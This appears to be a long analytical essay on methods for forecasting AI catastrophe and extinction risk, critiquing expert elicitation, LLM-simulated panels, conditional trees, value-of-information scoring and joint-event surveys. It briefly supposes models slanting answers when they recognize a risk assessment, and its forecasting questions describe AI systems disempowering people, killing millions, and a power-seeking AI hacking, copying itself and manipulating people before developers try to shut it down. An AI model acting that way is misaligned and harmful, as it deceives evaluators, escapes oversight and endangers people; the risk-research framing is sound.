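In the other leading proposal that Jackson and colleagues describe, Murray and others (2025) break a scenario such as a cyberattack into components: how often someone attempts it, the probability of success at each step, and the size of the harm. Modellers start from historical data on attacks without AI. They then ask experts how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each number, fit probability distributions to the answers, and sample from them many times to estimate yearly damage.

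Even if the experts answer each question well, the total can be far off if the steps are dependent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has five steps and experts think a new system's success rate at each step is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, for an average of 60%. If a simulation draws the five rates independently, the average probability of a successful attack is 0.6⁵, or 8%. If the system is instead either good at all five steps or bad at all five, the average is (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵)/2, or 30%. Experts who agreed on every step could therefore disagree almost fourfold about the attack, and a survey that asked only about single steps would not reveal the disagreement.

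Dependence can also matter for arguments that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence to a conclusion. The conclusion in this case is that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper takes a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which must hold, and treats them as independent. Under that assumption, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in every component to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

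Barrett and colleagues reached the 99.3% figure both by multiplying the probabilities and by adding up the chances of failure. The second method gives a bound that holds whatever the dependence between the components, because the chance that at least one fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. The 99.3% is therefore close to a worst case. If all seven components always succeeded or failed together, 95% confidence in each would be enough for 95% confidence overall. Developers who could show that the components fail together would have a much easier standard to meet, but they would have to elicit the dependence to show it.

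### Panels of language models

Barrett and colleagues got their probabilities from a Delphi panel made up only of language models. In an ordinary Delphi panel, experts answer separately, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues argue that using language models makes the procedure reproducible and potentially more transparent. It also removes the obstacle Gordon joked about, because language models don't get tired answering 1,560 questions.

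*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines simulated experts with cross-impact balances to generate scenarios for 2025 to 2050. The simulation adds uncertainty to each judgment according to the confidence attached to it. It also subjects the scenarios to random shocks, partly because ordinary panels may neglect extreme events. These shocks test whether a scenario survives them, but they don't provide evidence about how often two rare events coincide.

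The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were divided about simulated panels. Some objected that the method is new and lacks empirical support, but there was also strong interest in testing it, because few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well. Human forecasters might fill part of the gap, although it's unclear whether superforecasters can judge how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues cite some results in which language models' estimates were close to those of human experts, and others in which their estimates of cyber risks were internally coherent and plausible. These results don't show that the estimates are accurate. Jackson and colleagues also cite Selby and others, who found that language models favored well-documented contexts and that different models gave inconsistent answers.

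Another worry is circularity, since the models estimating the risk have the same basic design as the systems being assessed. More capable models might even recognize a risk assessment and slant their answers.

The panelists are not independent of one another either. Ten copies of a language model share training data and probably many mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging all ten gives about as much information as asking 1.2 independent experts. The copies could agree closely about the dependence between war and misalignment simply because they learned from the same articles.

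## How are conditional trees built, and how is a question's informativeness measured?

A conditional tree starts from the current estimate of a long-term risk and branches on nearer events that would change that estimate. McCaslin and colleagues developed the method between May 2022 and October 2023 and published their report in August 2024. Their ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100. They defined this as the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. Because nobody can check that forecast in time to act on it, they looked for nearer events whose outcomes would change people's estimates.

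### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They wanted a mix of worried and unworried people, but they recruited the experts through their funders' recommendations and their own networks, and most were worried. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in an earlier tournament by the same institute had said 3%. The researchers included the three superforecasters, who all put the risk below 10%, to provide some balance.

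The interviewer first asked for the interviewee's probability of extinction, then for an event that could happen by 2030 and would raise that probability the most. The interviewee had to consider the event at least 10% likely, although some judged this assuming that an earlier event in their tree had already happened. The interviewee listed candidates, chose the best or combined several, added some detail, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming the event occurred. The interviewee then did the same for 2050 and 2070. These dates didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly, so the interviewers began to let people choose their own. If someone's estimate was already very high, the interviewer might ask for events that would lower it.

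The 10% floor was there because an event that almost never happens makes a poor warning sign. Interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers asked how much each event would change the risk but not how likely it was, and they later regretted the omission. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

### Turning worries into forecasting questions

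Most of the answers were too vague to forecast, so a team of writers turned them into questions with exact criteria. One expert imagined AI locking many people out of control of their own lives in some administrative domain, for instance through a blacklist, while the authorities responded inadequately. The writers called their version "Administrative disempowerment warning shot". It resolves as "yes" if AI systems do at least one of the following in some country by 2030:

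- cut off 1% of the population from their financial assets for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long
- prevent 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year.

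The inadequate response is missing from this list. Writers were instructed to keep as much of the expert's meaning as possible, but to adjust thresholds or remove elements if the answer would otherwise be too predictable. These changes make the questions more informative, although they may no longer describe exactly what worried the expert.

The interviews produced 75 questions in all. Many overlapped, and several never received finished criteria.

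### A quick filter and a slower survey

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, giving the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. Five people who had worked closely with the concerned experts stood in for them and ranked the questions as they thought the experts would.

McCaslin and colleagues used these results to choose eleven questions for a longer survey, and they added two popular questions from forecasting platforms. To test the filter, they picked two of the eleven at random from the bottom half of both groups' rankings. The filter worked poorly for the experts. One of the random picks, about AI systems buying goods and services autonomously, came second when actual experts rated the questions for 2030.

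In the longer survey, the same eight superforecasters answered all thirteen questions and were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts, who had less time, each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so only four to six experts rated any one question. A supplementary survey later gave the superforecasters eight more platform questions and two interview questions that had failed the filter.

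These superforecasters gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%, and the experts gave it 16.8%. Since nearly everyone in the study was either a sceptical superforecaster or a worried expert, any difference between the groups could come from forecasting skill, professional background or how worried they were. All eight superforecasters had already taken part in an earlier project, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), where 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views debated the danger at length. Afterwards, the concerned side still put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%.

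### Measuring what an answer is worth

McCaslin and colleagues score each question by its value of information (VOI), the amount by which a person expects the answer to change their forecast of extinction. Decision analysts often use the term for the benefit of making a better decision, but this measure doesn't involve a decision.

To measure a change of forecast, the researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the new probability of extinction and q the old one,

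KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The measure is the average improvement in log score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, from switching to the new probability if the new one is right. It is zero if the forecast doesn't change. Because it depends on ratios, a move from 0.1% to 10% counts for far more than a move from 40% to 50%, although both are rises of about 10 percentage points.

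Before the answer is known, the person can only take an average over "yes" and "no":

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c)‖P(U))

The survey asked for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) but not P(U|not c), which can be calculated from the other three because P(U) must equal the average of P(U|c) and P(U|not c), weighted by the probabilities of c and not c. The three answers must therefore be consistent, and the survey asked respondents to revise any that weren't.

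VOI alone makes comparisons between people difficult. Someone who is almost sure that extinction won't happen has little left to learn, so even the best question gets a low score from them. The maximum is the value of learning the ultimate answer itself, which equals the entropy of U:

H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

The entropy is about 26 times as high at a probability of 17% as at 0.25%. Dividing VOI by the entropy gives the percentage of maximum VOI, which is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the question to remove. McCaslin and colleagues made this their main measure, though they devised it after collecting the forecasts.

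One superforecaster's answers on administrative disempowerment show how the calculation works. This person gave extinction a probability of 0.1% and disempowerment a probability of 0.5%, but put extinction at 10% if disempowerment happened. With logarithms to base 2, which give results in bits, the steps are:

1. If there is no disempowerment, the probability of extinction is (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
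2. The divergence is 0.529 bits if the answer is "yes" and 0.00022 bits if it is "no".
3. The VOI is 0.005 × 0.529 + 0.995 × 0.00022, or 0.00286 bits.
4. The entropy at a probability of 0.1% is 0.0114 bits.
5. The score is 0.00286 / 0.0114, or about 25% of the maximum.

This is a high score for an event to which the forecaster gave a 1-in-200 chance. In its online summary of the study (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute explains that an event scores low if it would cause a large update but is "vanishingly unlikely". But how unlikely an event must be to score low depends on the forecaster's initial estimate of extinction risk. Here half of the forecaster's total risk (0.05 of the 0.1 percentage points) comes from scenarios with disempowerment, so a "no" would halve their estimate. For an expert who starts at 17%, an event with the same 0.5% probability could score at most about 2%,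 even if it made extinction certain. Rare disasters are therefore more likely to score high among sceptics than among worried experts.

VOI can also be written as the mutual information between the indicator and extinction, which is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post about work with Rajashree Agrawal, gives code for this version. The code takes P(U|not c) as a separate answer and doesn't require the four probabilities to be consistent, on the grounds that if thinking about an event changes someone's mind about U, the event must be informative.

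That reasoning is doubtful. Suppose someone starts at 10%, thinks harder, and settles on 13% whether or not the event happens. The extra thought was useful, but learning whether the event happens would tell them nothing more about the outcome. The code would still give the question about 1.4% of the maximum.

### Which questions scored highest

The table gives some of the results. The update factors are averages across the superforecasters, and the last two columns are average percentages of maximum VOI.

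| Question | Resolves by | Update factor | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths, ineffectual response | 2050 | 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 13.4 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 2.5 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 2.4 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
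| Extinction-level pathogens feasible | 2030 | 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI investment, low safety indicators | 2070 | 1.3 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 0.8 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The top question resolves as "yes" only if AI systems kill more than a million people within a year without any human in charge intending it, and a panel then judges that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar incident by less than 10%. The superforecasters gave this a probability of about 6%. They expected the answer to remove only about a sixteenth of their uncertainty about extinction.

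The two highest averages each depended heavily on one person. On administrative disempowerment, one forecaster's score was 25%, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. The question about a million deaths was one of the two that failed the filter, probably because the filter ranked questions by the superforecasters' median. One extreme answer barely affects a median but can greatly raise a mean, and the published scores are means.

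No difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, every p-value among the superforecasters was 1, and the lowest among the experts was 0.638. The order of the questions in the table could easily change with a few more respondents.

There is slightly better evidence that the experts found later-resolving questions more informative. The average score was 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, against 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043), and the difference did not depend on any one question or respondent. If the experts are right, the events most informative about extinction won't be settled for decades.

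On average, the experts thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if administrative disempowerment happened. This puzzled one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who suggested that a warning shot might instead frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously. The institute replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that they may not expect this particular kind of incident to provoke a useful response. It added that the concerned participants in the earlier debate project thought a series of warning shots with many deaths or great damage would *lower* the risk, mostly for the reader's reason. This suggests that the response to an incident matters a great deal, but the disempowerment question did not mention it.

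### The comparison with popular platform questions

Interviews and question-writing are expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether they produced better questions than the hundreds about AI already on forecasting platforms. They chose ten of the most popular from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, excluding any directly about extinction and limiting the number written by well-known figures, whose followers inflate traffic to their questions. The superforecasters rated these questions by the same method.

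Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the thirteen interview questions outscored every platform question. The highest-scoring platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Two others, about language models beating chess grandmasters and AI generating full-length films, had scores that rounded to zero.

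The result for 2030 doesn't depend entirely on the forecaster with the 25% score. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the advantage would still be more than sixfold without that score.

But the comparison favored the interview questions. People on forecasting platforms pick questions they find interesting or important, and a question about a chess match between a grandmaster and a language model was not meant to indicate extinction risk. Most of the interview questions had also been filtered for informativeness, partly on the judgment of the same eight superforecasters, while the researchers had chosen the platform questions for popularity. The two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26% among the superforecasters, an average of 0.14%, compared with 0.12% for the ten platform questions. Two questions are very little evidence,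 but much of the ninefold advantage may come from choosing the best of 75 questions rather than from the interviews themselves. A fairer test would put a large sample of platform questions through the same filter.

Writing the questions may also take less work with a language model. At a small tournament at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference, participants rated one another's indicator questions and some written by a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. According to *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, the model's questions scored higher on average.

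### Why a high score says nothing about interaction

VOI combines the size of an update with the chance of making it, so a likely event with a small effect can outrank a rare one with a large effect. If someone puts the probability of extinction at 1%, an event with a 50% probability that would raise the estimate to 1.5% scores 2.4% of the maximum. An event with a 0.1% probability that would raise it to 10% scores only 0.26%. That ordering makes sense for someone deciding what to watch, but it would mislead someone asking which event is more dangerous. The score also doesn't show whether an event would raise or lower the estimate. The question about aligned AGI scored 0.37% among superforecasters, who on average became less worried when they supposed a "yes".

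A score for a single question can't reveal an interaction either. In the invented example of war and misaligned AI, only the first forecaster believed in an additive interaction, but the first and third gave the same answers about each event separately. Both therefore have VOI scores of 4.6% of the maximum for war and 5.8% for misaligned deployment.

Scoring the two events together would not be enough either. Learning about both war and misaligned deployment would be worth 8.2% of the maximum to the first forecaster and 8.8% to the third, who believes there is no additive interaction. Both scores are below 10.4%, the sum of the separate scores, because the two events are dependent.

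*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes how the overlap between questions can vary from person to person. Someone who explains two events by the same factor, such as the competence of institutions, might find the second answer redundant once they know the first. Someone who sees the events as separate problems might need both answers. A list of the highest-scoring questions could therefore include several that provide much the same information.

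McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They write that without information about how two conditions are related, it is impossible to tell whether their value together is "additive, synergistic, or antagonistic". They see this as a reason to ask questions that combine conditions, and suspect that most of the very best questions do. Experts often combined conditions on their own. Ten of the 25 questions about alignment joined different themes in ways the researchers considered distinctive, eight with "and" and two with "or".

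Such a question can show that an expert thinks a combination is important, but it doesn't measure the interaction. The question about a million deaths and an ineffectual response gives the risk of extinction if both happen. A "no" covers very different futures, since the deaths may never have happened, or they may have happened and the world responded well. The public version of the survey doesn't measure interactions either. McCaslin and colleagues put four of the most informative questions on Metaculus, each with a conditional pair about extinction, but each pair covers only one indicator. Only the survey of all sixteen combinations could show how the indicators interact.

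## What happened when forecasters judged combinations of events?

The forecasters thought that if four alarming events all happened, extinction caused by AI would be about eleven times as likely as they currently believed. But multiplying their earlier answers about the same four events would have given an increase of about 1,400 times. McCaslin and colleagues ran this survey between February and May 2024 with seven of the eight superforecasters from the main study. The researchers did not give it to the concerned experts because the task was complicated and laborious.

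### Four events, sixteen combinations

Two of the events had to happen by 2030 and two by 2050.

- Administrative disempowerment, by 2030: AI systems shut many people in some country out of essentials such as bank accounts, elections or jobs.
- Feasible extinction-level pathogens, by 2030: at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists think that within 70 years someone will be able to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction, and at least 30% think it would probably cost less than $5 million.
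- Mass deaths with an ineffectual response, by 2050: AI systems kill more than a million people, and the world does little to prevent a repeat.
- A power-seeking warning shot, by 2050: developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million, after it has done something like hacking, copying itself, manipulating people or seizing weapons.

The pathogens question doesn't mention AI, and it depends on what experts believe rather than on whether an attack happens. The last two events are much more closely related. An AI system that killed a million people would probably also have done something on the power-seeking list, and its developers would presumably try to switch it off.

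The researchers picked these events for their high scores in the main survey. For each period, they wanted the question with the highest average percentage of maximum VOI and the one that scored highest after adjusting for how high each person's scores generally were. They made one exception, in the later period. The question about high AI investment and poor safety indicators had the highest adjusted score, but they chose the one about power-seeking, which had a higher unadjusted score and did better when they resampled the answers.

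### Filling in the form

Each forecaster received a spreadsheet showing their earlier probabilities of extinction, of each event, and of extinction given each event. Below these, the spreadsheet listed a code for every combination of events. For events A to D, "A=1 B=1 C=0 D=0" means that A and B happen and C and D do not. Next to each code, the forecaster entered the probability of that combination and the probability of extinction given that combination. The codes came in blocks in random order. At the end, the forecaster could revise their earlier answers about single events.

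Exactly one of the sixteen combinations will come true, so the researchers made sure that each forecaster's probabilities added up to 100%. They also showed each forecaster the overall probability of extinction that the answers implied, which helps catch inconsistencies. For example, if someone believes that the overall risk is 0.1%, but gives one combination a probability of 1% and extinction a 20% chance if it occurs, that combination alone adds 0.2% to the overall risk.

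However, the sixteen probabilities can add up to 100% and still contradict a forecaster's earlier answers. For example, a forecaster who had earlier given disempowerment a probability of 5% could assign a total of 20% to the eight combinations that include it.

McCaslin and colleagues averaged the seven probabilities given for each combination and, separately, the seven probabilities of extinction if that combination occurred. They then weighted each average extinction risk by the average probability of its combination and added the results, which gave the group an overall risk of 0.94%. To get each combination's update factor, they divided the group's extinction risk in that combination by 0.94%.

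### The answers

The table shows the main results. The percentages marked "about" come from multiplying the published factor by 0.94%.

| What happens | Update factor | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall estimate | 1 | 0.94% |
| None of the four events | 0.3 | about 0.3% |
| Neither pathogens nor AI deaths | about 0.5 | about 0.5% |
| Both pathogens and AI deaths | 6.6 | 6.21% |
| All four events | 10.7 | about 10% |

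The two rows about pathogens and AI deaths come from a simplified tree, in which McCaslin and colleagues merged the sixteen combinations into four. "Both pathogens and AI deaths" therefore covers the four original combinations that include both events, whether or not disempowerment or power-seeking also occurs. The group gave this merged combination a probability of 2.82%.

On average, these forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only about one in ten even if four events all happened: AI took away many people's basic freedoms and killed more than a million people, the world responded badly, developers tried to shut down a power-seeking system, and experts thought a pathogen capable of ending humanity would be affordable. If none of the four happened, they put the risk at about 0.3%, slightly above the 0.25% that the same group had given on average for the overall risk in the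 main survey. Their average for the overall risk had risen since then, partly because two of the seven had raised their estimates about fourfold.

### Multiplying separate answers

Most forecasts about AI risk concern one event at a time, so one shortcut for estimating the effect of a combination is to multiply the separate update factors. The two surveys allow a rough test of this shortcut. McCaslin and colleagues don't make this comparison, and the multiplication below uses their published averages.

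| Events | Separate factors multiplied | Factor when judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens and AI deaths | 1.9 × 23.2 = 44 | 6.6 |
| All four | 13.4 × 1.9 × 23.2 × 2.4 = 1,418 | 10.7 |

Multiplying the main survey's 0.25% estimate of the probability of extinction by 1,418 gives 354%, which is impossible. The product for the pair is also impossible, even though it would raise the estimate to only 11%, because a combination with a probability of 2.82% can't have an update factor above 1/0.0282, or about 35.

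The shortcut does work under certain conditions. By Bayes' rule, the update factor for an event is its probability in futures that end in extinction, divided by its overall probability. The factor for two events together is likewise the probability of both in futures that end in extinction, divided by the overall probability of both. It follows that

joint factor = product of separate factors × (dependence in extinction futures / dependence overall)

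where "dependence" means how many times more often the two events coincide than they would if they were independent. Multiplying is therefore correct if the events are independent both overall and within the futures that end in extinction, or if the two kinds of dependence happen to cancel out.

### Why the products are so much higher

The obvious possible explanation is that the events overlap. If AI deaths and a power-seeking incident usually occur together, multiplying their factors counts much of the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, where mass deaths never happen without a power-seeking incident, someone who already knows about the deaths learns nothing from the incident. Dropping the incident's factor of 2.4 would reduce the product for all four events from 1,418 to about 590, which is still 55 times the forecasters' answer.

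Overlap explains even less about the pair. In the earlier surveys, the superforecasters gave feasible pathogens an average probability of 39% and AI deaths 6%. If the two were independent, both would happen in 2.3% of futures. The forecasters' figure was 2.82%, which is 1.2 times as high. Dividing the product of 44 by 1.2 only lowers it to 37. To lower it to 6.6, pathogens and AI deaths would have to coincide in extinction futures less than a fifth as often as they would if they were independent there. That is hard to believe, because one obvious reason to fear the combination is that an AI system might use the pathogens. This calculation is rough, since participation in the earlier surveys was slightly different, but it leaves a very large gap.

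The change in the starting estimate can't fully explain that gap either. If someone raises their overall estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% but keeps a conditional estimate of 10%, their update factor falls from 100 to 25. Even if we generously divide the new conditional estimates by the old overall average of 0.25%, the factor for the pair rises only from 6.6 to 25, and the factor for all four from 10.7 to 40. Both are still below 44 and far below 1,418. The true effect of the changed starting estimate is probably smaller, because people who became more worried overall likely raised their conditional estimates too.

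The 100% limit on probabilities does not explain why the products are so much higher than the forecasters' answer. Multiplying odds instead of probabilities keeps the result below 100%, and an estimate of 0.25% multiplied this way by 1,418 still becomes 78%. The forecasters' answer was about 10%, far below the limit.

Most of the gap seems to come from the averages. The 13.4 for disempowerment comes almost entirely from the forecaster who went from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of 100. The other seven averaged about 1, so as a group they thought disempowerment would make no difference. The 23.2 for AI deaths also depends on one strong opinion. Seven people answered that question, so their factors must add up to about 162. If six of them averaged 2, which is only a guess, the seventh must have given about 150.

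Multiplying averages like these can produce a combined factor that no forecaster believes. For example, one of eight forecasters might give one event a factor of 100 and a second event a factor of 1, another might give 1 and 100, and the other six might give 1 for both. The average factor is then 13.4 for each event, and the product of the averages is 179. If each forecaster instead multiplies their own two factors, two get 100 and six get 1, for an average of 26.

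Leaving out the two extreme answers shows how much this matters. With a factor of 1 for disempowerment and the guessed 2 for AI deaths, the product for all four events falls from 1,418 to about 9, close to the 10.7 that the forecasters gave. The product for the pair falls from 44 to 3.8, below the 6.6 that forecasters gave when they judged the pair jointly. The close match for all four events is partly luck. If the six less extreme forecasters averaged 1 or 3 for AI deaths, the product would be about 5 or 14. The joint answers also still include every forecaster. But no other change reduces the products nearly as much.

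The researchers also averaged the joint factors differently. For single events, they calculated each person's factor and then averaged the factors, but for combinations they averaged the probabilities first and calculated the factor from those averages. If one person goes from 0.1% to 10% and another stays at 4.2%, the average of their factors is 50.5, but their average probability rises only 3.3 times, because the second person's 4.2% makes up most of the starting average. One of the seven forecasters had an overall estimate of 4.2%, more than the other six combined, so the joint factors reflect that person's views far more than the single-event factors do.

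The choice of events made the mismatch worse. Disempowerment and AI deaths were each in the survey only because of one extreme answer, and picking the most extreme averages from a small group almost guarantees that some of them will overstate what the group believes.

The joint answers could still be inaccurate. Forecasters filling in sixteen rows may settle on moderate numbers out of fatigue, or fail to imagine how much worse the fourth disaster would make the first three. But one person could at least hold all the joint answers as a coherent view of the future, which is not true of the products. A fairer test of multiplication would compare each forecaster's joint answer with the product of that forecaster's own probabilities.

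The concerned experts' results can be misread in the same way. McCaslin and colleagues' diagram for this group has three questions, with average update factors of 1.9 for disempowerment, 1.4 for power-seeking and 1.5 for the absence of aligned AGI. Nobody asked the experts about all three happening together, and each expert saw only some of the questions. Someone who read the diagram as a path and multiplied the factors along it would wrongly conclude that the experts expect a 67% chance of extinction if all three happen.

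### Is there an interaction between pathogens and AI deaths?

For this pair, the additive interaction term is

6.21% − (pathogens only) − (AI deaths only) + 0.47%

The 0.47% is half the overall estimate, because McCaslin and colleagues say the current risk would halve if neither event happened. Their text doesn't give the risk with pathogens only or with AI deaths only, and "both" is the only merged combination whose probability it reports. So the interaction term is unknown on both the additive and multiplicative scales.

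The additive term is positive if the two missing risks add up to less than 6.68%. The four merged combinations must produce an overall risk of 0.94%, so a higher risk in futures with only AI deaths implies a lower risk in futures with only pathogens. If we use the 39% and 6% from the earlier surveys, pathogens happen without AI deaths in 36% of futures, AI deaths without pathogens in about 3%, and neither in 58%. The next table lists several possible values for the risk with only AI deaths and the results that follow from each.

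| Risk with AI deaths only (assumed) | Risk with pathogens only | Additive term | Multiplicative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | +4.4 points | 2.3 |
| 2.5% | 1.1% | +3.0 points | 1.0 |
| 4% | 1.0% | +1.7 points | 0.7 |
| 6% | 0.8% | −0.2 points | 0.6 |

The combination seems likely to be superadditive, but it wouldn't be if AI deaths without feasible pathogens were almost as dangerous as AI deaths with them. Some forecasters may think they are, because an AI system able to kill a million people in a world unable to respond wouldn't need a cheap pathogen to kill far more. On the multiplicative scale, the interaction could go in either direction, because the ratio falls below 1 if the risk given AI deaths without feasible pathogens exceeds about 2.6%.

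Merging the combinations also hides whether the other two events, disempowerment and power-seeking, happen. If either is more common in futures with both pathogens and AI deaths, part of the 6.21% is due to it. To isolate the interaction, we would have to compare the four combinations with neither disempowerment nor power-seeking, then check whether the result changes when one or both happen.

Much less is known about the interactions among all four events. Four events have six pairwise interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. The published factors show that the risk is about 9.8 percentage points higher if all four events happen than if none do, but not how much of that rise comes from each of the four separate effects and eleven interactions. If the events did not interact on the multiplicative scale, each would have to multiply the risk by 2.4 on average,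 since 2.4 to the fourth power is approximately the ratio of 10.7 to 0.3. That is modest compared with the separate averages of 13.4 and 23.2, although those are update factors, not risk ratios.

### How much of the total risk the pair carries

The forecasters gave futures with both pathogens and AI deaths a probability of 2.82%, and the risk in those futures was 6.21%. Multiplying the two gives 0.175 percentage points, or about 19% of the overall risk of 0.94%. If the forecasters learned that the two events would not both happen, their estimate of the overall risk should fall only to 0.79%. Someone who watched only for this combination would miss more than four fifths of the risk these forecasters see.

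Not all of the 19% is due to interaction, because pathogens and AI deaths would each have some effect alone, and even a future with neither carries some risk. If the risk with AI deaths only is 2.5%, the additive interaction term is 3.0 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 2.82% chance of both events gives 0.09 percentage points, or about 9% of the total. The interaction's share rises to 13% if the risk with AI deaths only is 1%, and falls to roughly zero if that risk is 6%.

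A government considering whether to prevent cheap pathogens would also need the missing numbers. If the 2.5% is right and the differences between combinations are causal, which the survey did not ask about, preventing the pathogens would turn futures with both events into futures with only AI deaths. That would remove about 11% of the total risk from the pair, not 19%. Prevention might remove more by also making futures with only pathogens safer.

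The combination of all four events contributes less to the total risk than the pair does, because it is one of the four combinations that make up the pair. Together, those combinations contribute 0.175 percentage points. Since the risk is about 10% if all four events happen, the probability of all four happening can't be higher than about 1.7%. If the events were independent and had the average probabilities from the earlier surveys, that probability would be only 0.14%, and the combination would account for about 1.5% of the total risk.

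The 19% also leaves out some of the fastest disasters. The question about AI deaths relies on a panel to judge how well the world responded during the following two years. If an AI system killed nearly everyone in 2040, there would presumably be no panel, so under the question's wording that future would count as one without AI deaths, even though it includes the outcome the survey is about.

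## What have forecasters said about AI combined with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and great-power rivalry?

Forecasters have linked AI to each of these dangers, but they have usually considered one condition at a time, which leaves some of the four cells empty. The most complete estimates are for biology, where a 2025 survey of experts fills three of the four cells. The conditional trees study has one question on nuclear weapons and one on rivalry. The nuclear question is loosely worded, and the rivalry question is about money and research, not war.

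### Pathogens, nuclear control and an arms race

In July 2023, McCaslin and colleagues asked how likely various events were by 2030, and how likely extinction caused by AI would be if each one happened. They asked only superforecasters the nuclear question, in the later supplementary survey.

| Event by 2030 | Respondents | Probability of the event | Update factor for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
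| Extinction-level pathogens feasible | 8 superforecasters | 39% | 1.9 |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible | 5 concerned experts | 25% | 0.8 |
| AI involvement in nuclear arms | 7 superforecasters | 18% | 1.5 |
| AI arms race, no clear winner | 8 superforecasters | 39% | 1.0 |
| AI arms race, no clear winner | 4 concerned experts | 38% | 1.1 |

None of these answers corresponds to a single cell, because each averages over futures with and without a misaligned system. The nuclear question is closer to the "both" cell because its condition combines AI with nuclear weapons, but a "no" could cover almost any other outcome.

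The superforecasters' factor of 1.9 for pathogens is more trustworthy than the very large factors for disempowerment and AI-caused deaths, which each came mostly from one person. The pathogen question was the one the superforecasters most agreed was informative, and nobody's score for it exceeded 5.2% of the maximum. The group's average answers imply a risk ratio of about 4.5 for feasible pathogens and 1.7 for AI in nuclear arms.

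The concerned experts moved in the opposite direction. With only five of them, this may be noise, but it could also make sense. Extinction counts here only if AI is a proximate cause, and if a small group can afford a pathogen capable of ending humanity, people may do terrible damage before AI can. An expert who starts near 17% has plenty of room to lower the forecast for this reason. For a superforecaster who starts at 0.25%, the pathogen may matter mainly as a weapon that an AI system could use.

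The nuclear question began as one interviewee's worry that countries would build AI into their decisions to launch. In its final form, any one of three things is enough for a "yes":

- an official of a nuclear power says that the country has put an AI system into its nuclear control system or launch protocol, or plans to
- an official blames an AI system for a malfunction or a launch
- AI becomes a main worry among nuclear risk experts, and the US government spends at least 0.1% of GDP on AI.

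The third could happen without AI having any role in nuclear weapons, and a government that secretly automated its launch procedure would not count. The 1.5 is therefore weak evidence of how much more dangerous AI would be if it controlled nuclear weapons.

The arms race question can also resolve "yes" in more than one way. The first requires that the American and Chinese governments each spend at least 0.5% of GDP on AI research over two years, that joint publications by researchers in the two countries become half as common, and that the smaller economy be at least 70% of the size of the larger. The second requires that private investment in AI reach 0.5% of world output and that the second most valuable technology company be worth at least 70% as much as the most valuable. A boom in Silicon Valley could meet the second set of conditions even if relations between governments were excellent.

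Neither group changed its estimate of extinction much. With the arms race at a probability of 39%, the update factor could have been as high as 2.6, so the small change can't be explained by forecasters already expecting the arms race. The value of information scores also make it unlikely that the average factor of 1.0 hides forecasters who moved in opposite directions. The score rises with a move in either direction, and the superforecasters averaged only 0.26% of the maximum. A forecaster with the group's average starting estimates who doubled their forecast of extinction would score about 4.5%, more than all eight superforecasters' scores added together.

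The forecasters were judging budgets, publications and market values, so their answers don't show that great-power rivalry hardly matters. The interviews also produced two questions about rivalry whose conditions could be met without any fighting. One was about low cooperation between the United States and China, with criteria such as export controls and falling trade. The other was about an American crash programme that historians later describe as part of a race. Neither appeared in the longer survey.

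### Language models and man-made epidemics

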